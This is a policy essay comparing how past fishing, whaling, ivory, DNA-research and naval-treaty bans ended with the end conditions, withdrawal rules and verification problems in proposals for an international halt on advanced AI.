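Any one party that wants fishing can end the Arctic agreement in 2037, whereas a quarter of the whaling commission's members can keep the whaling ban in place indefinitely. Until 2037, however, new rules under the Arctic agreement require consensus, so any one party can keep the area closed.

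That has already slowed the first step towards fishing. The parties were supposed to adopt rules by June 2024 for exploratory fishing, meaning small trial catches to show whether a commercial fishery is feasible. According to WWF, they missed the deadline because they disagreed about how to enforce the rules, which ecosystems to protect and whether they would have to approve each fishing plan jointly. They were still seeking consensus at a meeting in Tokyo in February 2026 (Inuit Circumpolar Council, 2026). Until they reach it, exploratory fishing is also prohibited.

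All ten parties, including Russia, China and the United States, attended the June 2025 conference, according to the report of the CAOFA Conference of the Parties (2025). Their cooperation through years of conflict over Ukraine is encouraging, but they have given up little for it. The agreement's preamble describes commercial fishing in the area as unlikely to become viable in the near future.

Under the same rule, the party most impatient to end an AI halt could do so on a predictable date. The other parties could use the years before that date to prepare a replacement. The Arctic agreement similarly requires its parties to provide for a transition to any new fisheries treaty they negotiate.

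### The end of the Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers, and the size of each ship. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan 315,000. The treaty and a later agreement also stopped these three countries from starting new battleships until the end of 1936.

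Under Article XXIII, the treaty would last until at least 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a party had given two years' notice. Notice from one party would end the treaty for all five. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. Finke mentions a 24-year period before Japan's notice, but the treaty had been signed less than 13 years earlier.

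Japan wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States, but they refused. The five countries met again in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out in January 1936. Britain, France and the United States then signed a weaker treaty that limited the size of individual ships but not of fleets. It allowed them to exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did so.

Britain started two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so, and the United States started one in October. In November Japan began the Yamato, which at about 64,000 tons was almost twice the old limit of 35,000 tons for a single ship. Its designers had started work in 1934, before Japan gave notice. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised their own limit to 45,000 tons because Japan would not reveal what it was building.

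The two years' notice prevented a surprise but gave all sides time to prepare for the race. Finke expects AI developers to prepare in the same way if they are confident that a fixed-term halt will not be renewed.

Japan would probably have broken or left even a permanent treaty, since the fixed date did not create its ambitions. But the date fell at a bad time. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert 2025) describes the political outlook as optimistic from 1919 to 1932, when states concluded 14 agreements on conventional arms, and as negative from 1933 to 1939, when they concluded three. Negotiators in 1922 could not have known that the treaty would need renewal during the worse period. New START's final date also came at a bad time, when its parties were barely talking.

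### What the successful liftings share

Four features might explain why some bans are easier to lift than others. The table compares the bans that had a way to resume the activity on these features. It also includes the whaling moratorium, whose review produced no catch limits.

| Ban | Measurable condition | Trusted body to measure it | Number of decision-makers | Did the users want to resume? | Result |
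|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish Cap cod | Yes, in the scientific advice | Yes | 12 | Yes | Reopened after 11 years |
| Recombinant DNA | No | No formal one | About 150 people, then NIH | Yes | Replaced by safety rules |
| Ivory | Partly | Yes, for trade controls | More than 100 countries | Yes, in southern Africa | Two sales, then none |
| Bering Sea pollock | Yes | Yes, but short of money | 6 | Yes, at least Japan | Condition not met |
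| Whaling | Yes, from 1994 | Yes | Up to 89 countries | Yes, but few members were users | Not lifted |

A measurable condition for lifting a ban helps, but the recombinant DNA pause ended without one, and the whaling commission had one and never used it. A large group can loosen a ban, as CITES members did for ivory, but they took years over each sale and then stopped allowing sales. In all three successes, somebody with influence over the decision wanted to resume the activity. The contrast with whaling is clearest for cod, since most of the countries that voted on Flemish Cap cod had fishing interests in the region, while most members of the whaling commission gain nothing from whaling.

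This sample is very small and uneven. Three of the bans were lifted, but one was lifted only in part and another was a voluntary pause among scientists. With four features and only five outcomes, many different explanations fit. The cases were also not chosen at random. Fisheries bodies have closed and reopened many other stocks, and a full count might give a different picture. Unlike the three successes, the naval treaty involved rival powers giving up a major military advantage, and its planned end led to an arms race.

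Many users would want to resume after an AI halt, and some of them would help decide when to lift it. They would have a strong interest in judging that the danger had passed. NAFO's members had much less to gain when they raised the cod limit above the scientific advice. The parties to an AI halt could guard against this by letting a scientific body set a cap each year, which governments could lower but not raise.

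## What proposals for an AI halt say about ending it

Governments have never halted a technology like advanced AI, so people who propose doing so reason from treaties about ships, missiles and the ozone layer. Most have focused on the limits and written little about how they would end. Finke addresses that question, and notes that some people see the lack of an agreed way to end the limits as an obstacle to any agreement.

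### A survey of earlier treaties

Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed an agreement capping training runs, while some less capable states remain outside it. The parties would raise the cap a step each time they met a condition for relaxing it.

Finke read the rules for ending or leaving START I and its successors, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, the ozone treaties and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of these treaties has a test that would end the whole treaty once the parties met it. Most have no end date and let a state leave after giving notice. The Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties also bar exit for the first three or four years.

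This finding is correct but less relevant than it seems, because a relaxation condition loosens a rule without ending the treaty. The Bering Sea pollock treaty contains a numerical condition of this kind, but Finke's survey left out fisheries agreements. The precedents for relaxation conditions are therefore somewhat better than the survey suggests, although the size of a fish stock is easier to measure than the safety of AI.

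Finke's survey also wrongly gives the NPT's notice period as six months instead of three. More seriously, Finke cites the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside state could catch up. Any party to that treaty could end it for everyone by giving notice, and Japan did. The treaty shows at most that a minimum term can hold for some years.

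### Four standards and seven options

Finke judges possible conditions by four standards. Accuracy means a condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to keep it unmet. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the parties have met it. Preservation of sovereignty means a government still has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks. Precedent means similar conditions have worked before.

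Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less fearful governments would give more weight to the other three standards. The table shows Finke's grades.

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
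| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are doubtful. A period without AI accidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, yet Finke concedes that calm during a halt is weak evidence of what would happen after it. Somebody who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an accident on purpose. One database attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors.

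Only progress in preparedness, meaning both safety research and society's ability to cope with more capable AI, gets a high grade for accuracy. A council of experts could judge it by estimating the chance of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the halt. Governments might reject the estimate because they weigh unemployment or rogue AI differently. Alternatively, the council could check whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

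Finke describes a misuse test that shows how such a list could go wrong. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material, and none succeeded on all ten forbidden tasks. The developers then opened the test to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If passing the private test had been the condition for raising the cap, the parties would have raised it just before learning that the safeguards did not work.

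### Five years, then perhaps two more

Finke recommends starting the halt before settling the conditions for ending it, since nobody can yet specify what adequate preparedness would be. A new organization would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

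Finke models the proposal on the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed states mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits two years later. Finke would put the binding limits first, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. The ozone treaties show that governments can start with a vague agreement and add limits later. They offer less evidence that governments already under a limit could agree on when to loosen it, which the whaling commission's members never did.

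A party could also leave Finke's halt on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. Finke based the notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members would want to be free of the cap before the data centre is ready. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build, but developers have completed a smaller frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four months.

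This leaves no time to detect the construction. If a member discovered it after two months and gave notice that day, the outsider could start training two months before the member was free to respond.

The calculation also depends on a high cap, roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. An outsider would need far less computing power under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so a thousand of them, which would fit in an existing building, could reach 10²⁴ in about a month. Finke accepts that the notice period should be shorter if smaller data centres are quicker to build.

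A short notice period helps members respond to an outside state, but it also gives a withdrawing member a longer head start over the others. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### A party that waits for the halt to expire

A leading state might join Finke's halt under public pressure and want it to end as soon as possible. It could reject every set of conditions the organization proposed and then refuse the two-year extension. Finke does not say what happens if the parties agree on neither conditions nor an extension, but recommends that the halt "should end after 5 years", so it would presumably lapse. The state would never have to break the agreement or claim that extraordinary events had occurred. In the meantime, it could buy chips and plan its first large training run. Finke suggests that the parties might have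 to restrict such preparation too, which would make the halt harder to enforce.

A known end date can also weaken compliance before it arrives. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5 for cheating alone and 3 for mutual restraint, a state that cheats in the final year gains 2 and has no later cooperation to lose. If both sides expect cheating in the final year, complying the year before protects no future cooperation either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Governments probably don't reason that far ahead, and the chance of an extension would give them some reason to comply, but the temptation to cheat would still be greatest near the end.

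Finke suggests that the agreement could let a chosen group of parties approve the conditions, so that one minor state could not block them. But the United States and China would surely both belong to that group, and either could still block the conditions.

A better default might be to raise the cap tenfold if the parties reached no agreement after five years, then hold it there for two years before raising it again. Stalling would then get a state a limited increase in the cap, rather than its removal or a permanent halt. However, even a tenfold increase might be too much.

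### Who would decide that the danger had passed

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty has no end date. It sets a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the parties would review at least once a year, and commits them to negotiate the creation of an international agency. The agency could lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

This agency would have a conflict of interest, because it would judge its own research on controlling powerful AI, and a favourable verdict would allow it to build the most powerful technology in the world. The draft also has a legal gap, because the agency could lift the cap but not the ban in a separate article on human-level AI and superintelligence, which applies whatever computing power they need. The draft contains no amendment procedure, so under the default rules of treaty law, ending the ban would require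 every party's consent.

Scher and colleagues also propose an agreement of unlimited duration. They suggest several conditions for lifting it, including years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They also suggest a global AI project under international monitoring as a condition. They leave the details open, and governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

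The decision would rest with the executive council, which can amend the agreement by consensus. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and either could keep the halt in place alone, as could any member added later. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the limits. Other countries could recommend changes but not block them, so recruiting small states, as both sides did in the whaling commission, could not prolong the halt.

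Leaving would be much harder than under Finke's plan. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, and during that time hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the others could sabotage or even bomb its facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties. They treat precedent as evidence that governments can adopt a measure, without assuming the measure will work.

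The surrender rule would remove the advantage of leaving, but only if the departing state obeyed it. A government that wanted to race would have little reason to give up its chips first. The other members could enforce the rule only by threatening sanctions or force, and a threat to attack American or Chinese data centres might not be credible. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips as a way to make enforcement easier, but both countries would have to install them while relations were still good.

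In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a much shorter proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not say who would certify that either condition has been met. It had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026.

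A survey could measure scientific consensus, but the result would depend on who was surveyed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the leading AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. The company staff know the systems best but also have the most to gain from resuming. Drafters would have to decide in advance who counts as an expert and what share of experts must agree.

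Public support is easier to poll but harder to interpret. The organizers' polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo, according to thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A global ban would raise the question of whether support in one country could outweigh opposition in another, and polls mean less in countries that restrict political debate. But the condition has the advantage of openly allowing the public to refuse to lift the ban even after scientists are satisfied, whereas the whaling moratorium's written rule mentioned only scientific advice.

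| Proposal | Duration | Test for lifting | Who decides | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No end date | Compelling evidence of safety | An agency yet to be created | 6 months |
| Scher and colleagues | No end date | Several suggestions, none final | United States and China at first | 12 months, with surrender of chips |
| Future of Life Institute | Until both conditions are met | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | Not stated |
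| Finke | 5 years, perhaps 2 more | Specified during the halt | The parties, or a chosen group | 4 months |

Politicians have given less detail. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently, though a later Congress could repeal the ban. In November, Trump spoke about AI guardrails without saying what they would be or how they would end.

### Would a halt become permanent?

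Moratoria on other technologies have sometimes ended with work resuming and sometimes with a decision to stop for good. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in 2017. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its plan to keep nuclear power stations running longer. Within months, parliament voted to close them all.

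During a public debate in 2023, opponents of an indefinite AI pause argued that it could follow the German pattern. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so requiring proof might keep the pause in place for decades. Unused computing power would also accumulate, and governments might hesitate to end the pause because AI capability would then jump suddenly. People who feared for their jobs would also have reason to prolong it.

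The same critics warned that training would become so cheap that only intrusive worldwide surveillance could sustain a long pause. This weakens the claim that a pause would become permanent, because a pause without such surveillance would more likely collapse. Some supporters reply that a pause was never meant to have a fixed length, and that governments would lift it once they agreed that AI was safe or that the remaining risk was worth taking.

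Some participants in the debate wanted a pause to last only until governments had set up a regulator. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the debate, gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example of what could follow, with no major nuclear accident since 1975 and no new nuclear plants until 2023. The claim about new plants is overstated, since many reactors opened in the late 1970s and the 1980s, but very few projects started after that. A regulator could formally end a halt but continue it in practice by refusing licences.

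Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates what a delay would cost people who are alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In the simplest version of the model that includes timing, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk that superintelligence kills everyone, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The yearly risk of death is m₀ now (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If research removes 10% of the remaining danger each year, r is about 0.105. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is then about nine years. With a risk of 20% it is eight months, and below about 19% there should be no delay at all.

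Such high risks are acceptable in the model because it counts only people now living and assumes that a successful launch would give them an average of 1,400 more years of life. It excludes future generations, who would never exist if everyone died. Bostrom leaves them for later work and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he apparently added that this was not a standpoint to endorse all things considered. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls arguments for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

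Bostrom also describes a way a halt could become permanent that does not depend on the model. When the planned date arrives, officials may decide to wait a little longer, and do the same at each new date. The people in charge are seldom very old or very ill, so they lose less from delay than others do. Competition would usually prevent this, but an international body with wide discretion over timing might keep postponing. The executive council in Scher and colleagues' draft would have that discretion, but it would consist of two rivals, and either could push for a decision by threatening to withdraw.

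Bostrom considers a tightly enforced global ban the form of pause most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. A loosely enforced ban would move the work to secret projects and uncooperative states. A leading developer that pauses alone, and only until a competitor catches up, avoids both problems. Bostrom also sees a possible role for a short joint suspension by the United States and China, with inspectors checking that the largest data centres are idle.

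Scher and colleagues accept a halt of several decades, because they expect alignment to be difficult and consider even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Bostrom also disagrees with them about when a pause should start. He would usually pause after developers have built human-level AI and before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the real system. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

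Much of this dispute is about how fast safety research would progress during a halt. Past moratoria cannot settle that, though they are more informative about the politics. The German case shows that a temporary measure can become permanent when much of the public already wants it to. But that case involved one country with other sources of electricity, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

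### Differences between AI and the historical cases

How far the historical cases apply to AI depends partly on whether outsiders can detect a violation. Satellites can find large data centres. Scher and colleagues write that a site with more than 10,000 H100 chips usually has its own electrical substation and gives off a recognizable pattern of heat. But satellites cannot show what the chips are computing, and a training run produces no equivalent of the shock waves that reveal a large nuclear test.

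Inspectors would therefore have to work inside the data centres. For suspected secret sites, Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours. The executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would also rely on their spies and on whistleblowers, and other countries would offer the whistleblowers asylum.

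A country might also be able to break out of an AI halt faster than out of a treaty limiting battleships or missile defences, which it would have to build first. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips under monitoring and use them to run existing AI models. They acknowledge that this might leave too little time to stop a state that openly broke out. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

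Better algorithms would make the cap less effective every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold annual improvement from a study published in 2024, before AI systems did much AI research themselves, so the current rate may be higher. Finke's halt would last five years before the parties had to agree on conditions, and it would not restrict research on algorithms. Even at the older rate, a training run at the cap after five years would achieve as much as one 243 times larger at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²¹ over those five years.

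Small clusters would become a problem too. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. At the speed given earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, then after three years the same chips could achieve the same result in 67 days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself.

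As better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train AI, Miotti would lower the compute cap at yearly reviews, while Scher and colleagues would restrict the research behind those algorithms. Lowering the cap works only as long as inspectors can find the smaller clusters. A research ban might be enforceable at first, since the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds, and inspectors could interview them and track their employment. These checks will reveal less as AI systems do more of the research. None of the weapons treaties faced the problem of better design replacing materials to the same degree, since even a well-designed battleship in 1935 needed thousands of tons of steel.

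Few states can currently develop frontier AI. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, and Scher and colleagues expect the next country to need a couple of years to catch up with China and the United States. An agreement between two states is easier to negotiate and monitor than one among the whaling commission's 89 members. But as training became cheaper during a halt, more countries would be able to reach the frontier. Third countries spent years developing missiles, which contributed to the end of the ABM and INF treaties. Under an AI halt, third countries could catch up without making their own discoveries if research continued elsewhere and became public.

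Finally, the cases differ in how much of the forbidden capability survived. Unlike the treaty that required countries to destroy tanks, an AI halt that allowed people to keep using current models would preserve most of the chips and many of the skills. Developers could then resume within weeks, which would make the halt easier to lift but would also mean that a collapse did its damage quickly. Dismantling the chips would slow both a breakout and a legitimate restart. The skills would be harder to remove. Scher and colleagues point to a programme from the 1990s that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their knowledge. AI researchers could similarly move to safety work during a halt, and would keep much of the expertise needed to resume.
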